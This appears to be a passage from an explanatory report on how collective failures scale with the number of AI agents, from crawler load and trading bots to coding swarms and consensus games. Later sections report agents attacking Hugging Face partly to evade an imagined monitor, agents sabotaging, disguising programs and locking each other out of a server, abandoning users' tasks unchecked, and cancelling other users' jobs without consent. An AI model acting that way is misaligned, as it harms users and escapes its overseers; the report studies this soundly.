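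Crawlers cost more to serve than people do. Wikimedia answers many of its readers' requests from copies of popular pages on nearby servers. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and those requests more often go to the main data centre. In a presentation to internet engineers, Wikimedia said that bots make 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. If both shares describe the same kind of request, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive. Similar behaviour among crawlers would help, because a thousand requests for the same page would add little load if a nearby copy answered them all.

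Steady growth in crawling also leaves Wikimedia less spare capacity for the surges in traffic that it built its systems to handle. When cardinals elected Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, for example, readers rushed to the article about him while editors kept changing it, which made the stored copies out of date.

A service can fail when it runs out of spare capacity. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that in May 2026, half of outside queries to Wikidata's query service timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia tentatively linked the outage to suspected OpenAI agents, which it says sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries. Spread evenly over a month, 500,000 queries would be about one every five seconds. The total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how closely the queries were bunched and how much work each one took.

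The load is growing elsewhere too. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) cites data from the company 51Degrees showing that visits by AI harvesting bots rose more than 60% in 12 months. *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (Techdirt, 2025) describes open-source software projects struggling with crawlers, and *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, 2026) reports that bots are slowing or crashing library websites.

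None of these reports gives the number of crawlers. One operator can send requests from thousands of addresses, and some bots pose as people. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the Wikimedia Foundation found that visits it had attributed to humans came from bots designed to avoid detection. The figures show load rising on many sites, but they are not enough to calculate how failures grow with the number of agents.

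### Trading bots and failed transactions

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and each new block has limited space. When a token has different prices on two exchanges on the same blockchain, trading bots race to buy it on one and sell it on the other. Usually only the first bot makes money. The others' transactions fail, but they often still take up space in the block.

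*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) documented bots on Ethereum competing to go first by offering higher fees. Solana's fees are much lower, so bots there could afford to send many copies of the same transaction. Solana stopped for about 17 hours in September 2021, after bots flooded it during a token sale, and for about seven hours in April and May 2022, after bots competed to buy new digital collectibles. Data from the analytics company Dune showed that about 75% of Solana transactions, excluding the votes its computers use to agree on new blocks, were failing at the peak in April 2024.

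The 75% figure overstates the harm to ordinary users, because bots sent most of the failed transactions and expected many of them to fail. A bot that earns $10 from one success and pays a tenth of a cent for each failure can afford almost 10,000 failures for each success. These failures can still harm other users by delaying their transactions or making them more expensive.

Adding capacity might not relieve congestion. Flashbots, a company that designs systems for ordering transactions, reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that speculative attempts by bots absorbed nearly all the capacity added to the blockchain Base between November 2024 and February 2025. Extra capacity keeps fees low, which makes it worthwhile to send more attempts. Congestion can therefore persist even when capacity per agent (the capacity ratio) rises, because each agent tries to use more.

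Charging for failed attempts addresses the cause more directly. After the 2022 outage, the developers of the software that sold the collectibles announced a small penalty for invalid purchases. As with crawlers, though, the records count transactions, not bots, so they don't show whether more bots arrived or existing bots sent more transactions.

### Games in which the popular choice loses

In 1994 the economist Brian Arthur described a bar, El Farol, that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 of its 100 regulars go on the same night. If they all use the same method to predict attendance, the prediction is wrong, because they all go when they expect a quiet night and all stay home when they expect a crowd. Challet and Zhang later simplified the problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. The drivers who all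 switched roads each day faced much the same problem.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave language models a version of this choice. In each round, four agents decided separately whether to ask for a resource that could serve two of them. An agent gained a point if it asked and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that asked at random half the time would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

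That random benchmark is hard for these agents to match, because the researchers told them to maximise their own scores. An agent that holds back wins only if all three others ask, so asking half the time is too cautious. If all four follow the same strategy and none can gain by changing its own, each asks about 65% of the time and overloads happen in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was close to 57%, and only the larger models did clearly worse. Mori and Johnson also warn that other conditions, including the agents' assigned personalities, may have differed between the two groups.

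Agents can overload a resource frequently without acting together. Four independent agents that each asked for the resource 74% of the time would have overloaded it as often as the larger models did. In another test, three agents competed for a resource that could serve only one. They overloaded it in 89% of rounds when their prompts described them as optimists, compared with 25% when the prompts described them as cautious. Correlations within each group were weak, so the optimists overloaded the resource mainly because they asked for it too often.

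Mori and Johnson also describe a milder result from Takata and colleagues, who placed 20 GPT-4o agents in a version of the El Farol game where they could talk to one another. Attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Seven small models and a scarce resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied the capacity. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them, under five levels of sophistication:

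| Level | Models | Agents adapt | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

At level 1, each agent asked at random with a probability equal to the capacity ratio. At levels 3 to 5, each agent's model received the recent demand as a list of digits, such as "3,1,2,4", and predicted the next one. A separate program turned this prediction into the probability that demand would stay within capacity. An agent could follow the prediction or do the opposite, depending on a number called its disposition, and a weighted coin toss then settled whether it asked. Adaptive agents changed their dispositions in response to wins and losses. Johnson simulated levels 3 to 5 in 20 runs of 500 rounds at every capacity, and calculated the first two levels mathematically.

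When the resource could serve fewer than half the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most, though levels 4 and 5 also overloaded it often. With room for four or more agents, levels 4 and 5 had the fewest overloads, and overloads almost disappeared at the highest capacities. Learning and a mixture of models made overloads more common below a capacity ratio of about 0.5 and less common above it. Johnson found the same turning point with 11 and 15 agents.

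Among 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve six and increased them by 8.9 points when it could serve ten. Johnson explains that when agents split into opposing groups of about three, they can't all ask at once, which helps when capacity is scarce. With more capacity, the same groups make demand fluctuate more than necessary.

There may be a simpler explanation for the turning point. At level 5, about three or four agents asked on average even when the resource could serve more. Seven agents that ignored the game and tossed fair coins would average 3.5. The next table compares how often they would overload the resource with the rate at level 1:

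| Capacity | Level 1 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The coin tossers do worse than level 1 up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards, so they have the same turning point although they don't learn. At a capacity of one, their 94% is close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured at level 5. Low overload at high capacity may therefore partly reflect agents leaving much of the resource unused. Level 1 also has an advantage, since its designer must know both the capacity and the number of agents.

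Johnson also reports that some level 5 agents won 84% of rounds when the resource could serve only one agent. But holding back from an overloaded resource counts as a win, so the agents got access to the resource in few of those wins.

The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters and included GPT-2, which dates from 2019. They could only continue a list of digits. They had no information about the capacity or the number of other agents, and they couldn't reason about what the others might do. Learning changed an agent's disposition but never its model, and a separate program created the groups. Johnson argues that cheap devices without reliable internet access will run models of about this size. The experiment may be informative about such devices, but it is weak evidence about current language-model agents, which can read a capacity limit, discuss it and write a program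 to share the resource.

### How correlation changes total demand

Even if each agent asks for a sensible amount on average, total demand can swing widely if they tend to ask at the same time. Let s² be the variance of one agent's demand, which measures how much it fluctuates, and let r be the average correlation between two agents. A correlation of 0 means that they vary independently, and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of total demand from N agents is

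N s² (1 + (N − 1)r)

The agents' own fluctuations contribute N s² to the variance of total demand, and the correlations between each agent and the N − 1 others add N(N − 1)r s². With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, total demand has about 11 times the variance it would have if the agents were independent. The typical swing, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3.3 times as large.

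Suppose each agent asks half the time and the operator provides 10% more capacity than average demand. If total demand roughly follows a bell curve, overloads occur in these shares of rounds:

| Agents | Capacity | Independent agents | Correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 25% | 27% |
| 100 | 55 | 14% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 550 | 0.07% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | Almost never | 16% |

The capacity ratio is 0.55 in every row. Independent agents become much safer in large numbers because their differences average out, but slightly correlated agents become hardly any safer beyond 1,000. A test with 20 agents would barely show the difference between the two groups.

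In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call the part of the variance that doesn't average out a "risk floor". They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how correlated the models' decisions were after accounting for the gap between a share's price and its true value. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. However, the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

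Correlation can also be useful when the information that agents share is accurate. In simulated markets, replacing traders that acted at random with accurately informed language models kept prices closer to their true value. Ross and colleagues then gave every model commentary falsely claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, average pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone.

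In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) directly measured how correlation affects competition by having 11 language-model agents play the minority game. Every agent received the same history of winning sides. When all 11 ran on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, their choices were uncorrelated and the variance matched that of coin tosses. When all ran on the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.16 and the variance was 2.59 times as high, almost exactly the 2.6 the formula gives.

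At most five of the 11 agents can win a round. On average, about 4.1 won when all used the smaller model, Flash-Lite, and 3.3 when all used the stronger one, Pro. A single Pro agent did slightly better than the ten Flash-Lite agents it played with, but when six of the 11 used Pro, they did worse than the five using Flash-Lite. This was a small pilot with two models and at most three runs of each arrangement. If the correlation between agents' choices stayed at 0.16 among 1,000 agents, the variance would be about 161 times that of independent choices, but nobody has tested whether it would.

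### Solar inverters that would have switched off together

A rule that is harmless for years can become dangerous as more machines follow it. Europe's electricity grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when supply exceeds demand. From the mid-2000s, German rules required small solar systems to disconnect immediately if the frequency passed 50.2 hertz.

This rule was sensible when few systems followed it. If 1,000 rooftop systems producing 10 kilowatts each switch off, the grid loses 10 megawatts, which slightly reduces the surplus. But by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, much of it under this rule, while the European grid kept about 3 gigawatts of fast reserve to cover a sudden loss. On a sunny day, a small rise in frequency could have switched off solar generation equal to several times that reserve at once. The frequency would then have dropped sharply,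 risking widespread blackouts.

Many European solar inverters were set to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, but a mass disconnection never happened. In November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in one of them rose well above that threshold. It was after 10 PM, however, and the panels were producing nothing. A record of past failures would therefore have shown no mass disconnections as solar power grew. Ordinary variation in output wouldn't have revealed the danger either, because it depends mostly on sunlight. The shared setting mattered only above 50.2 hertz, where the correlation between inverters would have jumped to nearly 1.

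Germany's System Stability Ordinance of 2012 required owners to modify about 300,000 larger solar systems, with deadlines running to the end of 2014. Many inverters received new settings that reduce output gradually as the frequency rises. Others received a range of cut-off frequencies, so they would no longer all switch off together. Germany could therefore keep adding solar panels without increasing the risk of a simultaneous shutdown.

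### Copies of one model that make the same choice

Language-model agents can make the same choices without being given a common rule. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to answer open questions, such as naming a city. When the researchers rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people agreed 31% of the time. When they rewarded different answers, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

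The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy had little effect. Pairs of different models made the same choice less often than copies did, but more often than people. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found that copies of a model do well in games that reward matching and badly in games that require them to choose differently from each other.

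Anthropic observed the same tendency in a group of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 have at least a 35% chance of both having chosen that name. A duplicate name is usually easy to fix, and Anthropic doesn't report any lasting damage. The agents had unusually little reason to differ, because they had the same model, task and starting time.

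A randomly chosen delay or name can separate identical agents, but a language model may not use randomness well on its own. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number to use or ignore. With six Pro agents among the 11, the variance fell from 1.60 to 1.06 times that of coin tosses, though the lower figure is from a single run. Few of the agents' choices followed the number, and the Pro agents still did worse than the others. Ballestero and colleagues got more varied answers by telling models to list many options before picking one at random. An ordinary program can make random choices more reliably, as *HiveMind* does when it adds a random delay to each retry.

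Similar behaviour and rapid retries combined in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or one for about every 20,500 requests. Anthropic doesn't report how many agents took part in that run or how a smaller group behaved, so the figures can't show how the number of requests grew with the number of agents. But the request rate alone could account for much of the total. A program that sends 30 requests a second sends 108,000 in an hour, whereas one that waits a second after its first rejection and doubles the wait each time sends 12.

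## Experiments that vary the number of language-model agents

Few experiments change the number of language-model agents while keeping the task the same. Anthropic ran one as part of the same research that produced the flooded job queue and the duplicate branch names. It gave each swarm of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm ran on one of five Claude models.

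### Coding swarms of 10 to 80 agents

An agent proposes a change to the shared code by opening a pull request. The change takes effect once someone merges it into the main version. If two agents have edited the same lines, their pull requests conflict, and someone has to reconcile them before merging both.

Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the share fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, those models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Each agent opened only about one an hour, but while an agent spent an hour on a change, the others opened about 80 more. According to Anthropic, the pull requests often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them.

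Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, but only because they hardly worked together. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which is the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files where the agent wrote most. An agent that wrote 90% of its only file scores 0.1. With these two models, the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files, so few pairs of agents could conflict, even among 80. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged a high share of their pull requests and shared a fair amount of code, and their code-sharing score was high only compared with the other models' scores.

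A larger swarm can merge a smaller share of its pull requests and still finish more work. Suppose 10 agents open 120 pull requests and merge 80% of them, while 80 agents open 960 and merge 20%. The larger swarm merges twice as many, 192 instead of 96, but it leaves 768 unmerged instead of 24. The number of unmerged requests would then grow roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7. A high merged share also doesn't guarantee a good product. All the games were poor, with baffling interfaces, and giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference.

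Agents interfere with each other less when they don't depend on one another's work. In another test, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 were outside the parts of the code where the separate agents had to look, and within those parts both groups used a similar number of tokens per flaw. VentureBeat describes compatible research from Google and MIT, in which extra agents helped with some problems and mostly added overhead on others.

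### Groups that pool partial evidence

Agents can also fail as a group even when their work doesn't conflict, by agreeing on a wrong answer or never agreeing. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this with groups of 4 to 128 agents that had to identify a hidden flag from a list of 28 countries. Each agent saw one randomly placed piece covering a sixteenth of the flag. Some pieces were enough to identify the flag, but others could lead an agent to the wrong country. For example, Yemen's flag has red, white and black stripes, so a piece without any black could also come from Austria's.

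The agents talked in random pairs. In each pair, one agent named a country and gave a one-sentence reason, and the other added the message to its memory, which held the last eight messages. The number of conversations was proportional to group size. In the main test, which used GPT-4o, groups of 16 had the highest average share of agents with the right answer at the end.

Pavlova and Tanaka counted a game as a consensus if at least 85% of agents named the same country, and as a split if there was no consensus and at least two countries each got at least 25% of the answers. Answers in the remaining games were more scattered. The ranges below show how the results change under stricter or looser cut-offs.

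| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, a summary for NTT Research, the company behind the experiment, Shaw warns that the peak at 16 agents is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. The decline after the peak is less certain than the change in how groups failed. With only about 38 games at each size, the drop in correct consensus amounts to roughly five games, which could be chance. Wrong consensus fell from at least ten games with 4 agents to none with 128, which is much less likely to be chance.

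A simple calculation shows why larger groups might split. Suppose 10% of pieces clearly identify the flag and 2% point clearly to one wrong country. The chance that a group has each kind of evidence depends on its size:

| Agents | At least one clear piece | At least one misleading piece | Clear but no misleading pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 32% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 59% |
| 128 | Almost 100% | 92% | 8% |

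Small groups often have no good evidence, so they may agree on the first guess. Groups of 16 often have an agent with the right answer and none that are confidently wrong. Groups of 128 nearly always have both agents with the right answer and agents that are confidently wrong, and neither side can persuade the other.

This explains the splits better than it explains the fall in accuracy. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model, if undecided agents copy others without favouring either answer, the average share with the right answer never falls as the group grows. Pavlova and Tanaka found a peak in that share only after they made undecided agents favour the truth slightly and used the mix of evidence measured in the actual games.

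Larger groups were also harder to correct. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, accuracy improved by 40% in groups of 8 but by only about 17% in groups of 128. However, they argue that a split can be safer than a false consensus, because some agents still hold the right answer. A split is also easier to notice, since an operator who doesn't know the answer can see that agents disagree but can't tell a wrong consensus from a correct one.

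### The naming game

In a naming game, agents try to choose the same word as one another, and no word is better than any other. In each round, two agents picked at random each choose a word without knowing the other's choice. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. The whole group usually comes to agree on one word, although nobody asks it to, because agents remember which words worked.

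In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran this game with four language models and eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall". Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's memory covered its last five encounters.

Flint and colleagues simulated the large groups instead of calling a model for every choice. With two words and five remembered encounters, an agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states, so they gave each model a prompt for every state and recorded how likely it was to choose each word. The simulated agents then looked up these probabilities. When the researchers also ran the game with the models themselves, the results agreed closely.

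Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups favoured "African", and more strongly as they grew:

| Agents | Games ending in agreement on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, the word that gains an early lead by chance usually wins, but in a large group luck averages out and a slight tendency in how agents respond to past encounters decides the result. Similarly, if each voter in an election independently has a 52% chance of choosing candidate A, then A wins 53% of elections with three voters, 66% with 101 and nearly all with 10,001.

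The group size at which the outcome became certain varied widely by model and word pair. Two agents were enough for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall". For Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White", chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000. A few combinations didn't follow the pattern. For example, large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young".

A group could also settle on the word its members initially disfavoured. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". An agent's first choice depends only on the model's initial preference, but its later choices depend on how it reacts to matches and mismatches, and those reactions can favour the other word. A prediction based on testing one agent, or even five, would therefore have been wrong for a larger group. In an announcement from City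 St George's, the London university where the study was based, the researchers recommend testing a range of group sizes.

Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preference. Neither of the words the agents chose between was correct, so the agents had done what the game rewarded. The groups also contained copies of a single model, and any agent could meet any other, which would be unusual in a real deployment.

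### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in August 2026) reports that larger groups of agents found it harder to agree. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions. At each step, one agent received a list of all the others and their current opinions, then chose its own. Each agent made this choice ten times on average.

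For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same curve:

P = ½ (1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. In a group divided 60 to 40, m is 0.2. If β is 3, an agent joins the majority 77% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is 1, it does so about 60% of the time, which keeps the majority at its present size. If β is below 1, the majority shrinks towards half.

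Complete agreement needs a stronger force (β) in a larger group. Even when everyone agrees, each agent switches at its next turn with a probability of about e^(−2β). With N agents, the expected number of dissenters is below one only if β is more than about half the natural logarithm of N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Yet for most models, β fell as groups grew.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that could reliably agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for reliable agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, since only one run measured how long 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree. These models are old and the limits rose quickly with capability, so the numbers probably don't apply to current models.

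*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. In its tests, agents always recognised a 75-to-25 majority, whatever the group size, but got worse at detecting a slight majority as the list of opinions grew. But De Marzo and colleagues found that lengthening the list made no major difference in simple counting tasks, so poor counting may not fully explain the limit. If perception is the main problem, a short program that counted the opinions and reported the totals might let much larger groups agree.

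The difference in what agents could see also helps to reconcile De Marzo and colleagues' results with those of the naming game. An agent in the naming game remembers five encounters whether the group has ten members or 10,000, while each new member in their experiment makes every agent's list longer.

### When agreement is a failure

Agreement is useful when a group is choosing an arbitrary name, but it does harm when the group agrees on something false or when its members need to make different choices.

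Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts given to every member favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among individual members. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%. When a group chose wrongly, either the agents that held the facts for the right option didn't share them or the others gave those facts too little weight.

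Agents may even give wrong answers to questions they would get right alone. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-ups to De Marzo and colleagues' work. In one, models that had made no mistakes comparing the lengths of lines often answered wrongly after a prompt said that other participants had chosen the wrong line. In the other, groups of 50 agents often became stuck on positions that went against their members' own preferences or safety training. A few agents instructed never to change their position could convert the rest, who stayed converted after the researchers removed those few.

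Something similar happened outside a planned experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pavlova and Tanaka's summary of an independent investigation, a few agents wrongly concluded from a paper about the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject solutions that didn't use the intended flaw. No such check existed, but the claim spread on a message board where agents posted more than 70,000 messages, and trying to avoid the imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack. A few agents expressed ethical hesitation, but it rarely changed what they did.

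The shared beliefs formed while the group was fairly small, and many more agents joined later. The number of agents therefore probably mattered more for the scale of the attack than for the original mistake. Correcting the claim early would have meant persuading fewer agents.

Agents can fail as a group when they all draw the same sensible conclusion. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose where to send jobs. When agents running on one of the models had the same record of an earlier success, all of them chose the same option in each of 24 trials, which left capacity unused elsewhere. The study could predict the average loss by assuming that each agent chose independently with the same strongly skewed probabilities, so the agents didn't need to influence one another to produce it.

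*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that a warning about what other drivers might do led agents simulating drivers to mistakenly avoid the road with less traffic, presumably because each expected the others to rush there. People given the same warning were more willing to take that road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of less than an hour, but none of the agents did.

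### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

Agents working for different people also have different goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a team in which every user had their own agent with a single coordinator that served all the users. Up to five recent models took part, in four settings where the users' requests competed for something limited. Even with a way to send messages, teams did worse overall in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them:

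| Shared resource | Agents in a team | Score | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 4–16 | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | 4 | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | 17–52 | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

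In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team did.

The effect of group size is clearest in the computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. The jobs started automatically, so unless someone cancelled the less important ones, much of the budget could be spent on jobs that never finished.

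Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of 4, compared with 10% in teams of 16. A typical Sonnet 5 team of 4 therefore had between two and three active agents, while a typical team of 16 had between one and two. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that acted dropped from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent acted in the last third of the night.

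Larger teams also scored worse, and Paliskara and colleagues linked this mainly to tokens spent on unfinished jobs, but also to low participation and late starts. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so harder scenarios could explain some of the decline.

Interfering with others sometimes helped the group. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because cancelling a minor job frees tokens for an important one. The owner of the cancelled job would still have reason to complain, but counting every unwanted cancellation as a failure would make the more productive teams look worse.

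Adding an agent whose only job was to lead the team raised scores at every team size. Leaders instructed to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in teams of 16. The comparison favours the leaders because they were also told not to divide the budget equally, while the coordinator was asked only to do its best for everyone.

In the merge queue scenario, four changes needed 130 minutes of testing before a deadline 105 minutes away, so the agents had to drop one. Teams often merged changes in the order they became ready. Without guidance, adding a leader cut Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which changes mattered most, without adding a leader, raised the score from 65% to 97%.

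The personal assistants had a timing problem like the one behind the Amazon outage. In 94% to 99% of completed team bookings, the agent that placed the order had been sent the special request, but the message had reached that agent's working text in only 47% to 67%. When it hadn't, the agent usually placed an order that ignored the request. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes. Allowing only a leader to place the order helped only slightly more than rerunning.

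In the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81% without direct messages and 70% with them in matching runs, although the teams without messages could still read shared notes about patients. Many failures came from agents that had the necessary facts but offered patients a later appointment. Clearer booking instructions raised the score of teams that could exchange messages to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. These instructions removed most of the failures without reducing the number of agents, which ranged from 17 to 52 per team.

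### Responsibility in teams

The idle agents resemble bystanders at an accident who each assume that someone else has called for help, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a cause of misbehaviour in cooperative teams, where the agents don't serve rival users. The paper builds on research that Paliskara and colleagues also cite. In that research, teams of agents staffing simulated consulting and software firms were more effective than individual agents but kept less closely to the behaviour their developers intended. *Aligning AI Teams* concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent diffusion of responsibility.

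Whether a larger team misses more problems depends on how quickly each member's effort falls as the team grows. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain problem 80% of the time. In a team of ten whose members check independently, each needs to check only about 15% of the time for the team to match that rate. If each checks 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them checks falls to 65%. But copies of one model may all skip the same check, so a real team could do much worse than this calculation suggests.

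Putting one agent in charge avoids the problem because the check becomes that agent's job, however many others there are. But the merge queue shows that an agent assigned to lead also needs guidance, and relying on one lead creates a single point of failure.

### Three agents with contradictory tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when agents' instructions can't all be satisfied, as with the Wikipedia bots that kept changing each other's links. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared server. None knew about the others at first. They had four hours per run, and Anthropic did 120 runs for each model.

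With every model, the agents soon began to treat the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. They undid one another's work, shut down rival programs, disguised their own programs and sometimes locked the others out of the server. The Wikipedia bots had repeated the same two edits for years because their rules allowed nothing else. Language-model agents can look for new methods when the first one fails, so a similar disagreement can escalate within hours.

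In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, the contest ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed on a resolution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. In some runs, all but one agent gave up. Agents that reached a truce often removed their harmful code, apologised in a shared file and asked a person to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest between the three versions and the losers accepted the result.

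Runs that end in a truce can still include earlier failures. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and later reversed the lockout. The agents that lost a speed contest also abandoned what their users had asked for, apparently without checking with those users.

The experiment measures how severe a conflict can become, and it shows that severity can change greatly while the number of agents stays fixed. Because it always used three agents, it can't show how conflicts grow as agents are added.

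### Shared codebases at companies

Outside experiments, coding agents work alongside people in much larger existing codebases. Honeycomb, a software company, merged about 30 changes into its main codebase on a peak weekday in early 2025 and about 74 in April 2026. AI helped write or review most of the new code. Over roughly the same period, the codebase doubled from 0.97 million to 1.94 million lines.

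Merges per million lines rose only from about 31 to 38 because the codebase also grew. If changes were spread evenly across the code, the number of pairs of same-day changes close enough to conflict would have roughly tripled, compared with a sixfold increase if the codebase had stayed the same size. Real changes cluster in a few popular files, so conflicts could have increased faster or slower than this, and the figures count only merges.

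The tools that handle code changes can run out of capacity before conflicts become the main problem. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that Claude assists with every change by default on one of the company's teams, and that the systems that build and test code may have trouble keeping up. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* reports that the company's merges per day grew more than tenfold and that source control, the system that stores and combines changes, became its biggest bottleneck in development. The company moved to its own system within five months.

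A testing queue shows how such a bottleneck can appear suddenly. If each change needs ten minutes of testing and a company tests one at a time, it can merge at most 144 a day. At 140 changes a day the queue stays manageable, but at 160 it grows by 16 a day. Testing changes in batches raises the limit, but one faulty change can then hold up the rest of its batch. If 2% of changes are faulty, a batch of 10 fails 18% of the time and a batch of 50 fails 64% of the time. Ten busy agents can reach the limit as easily as 100 slow ones, because the queue's growth depends on the total number of changes they submit.

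## What can be projected for widespread deployment of language-model agents

Outside companies' own codebases, agents now shop, book travel and send emails for millions of people. To project how often these agents will interfere with one another, we would need to know how many of them use the same resources at the same time, which the published figures don't measure.

### What the deployment figures count

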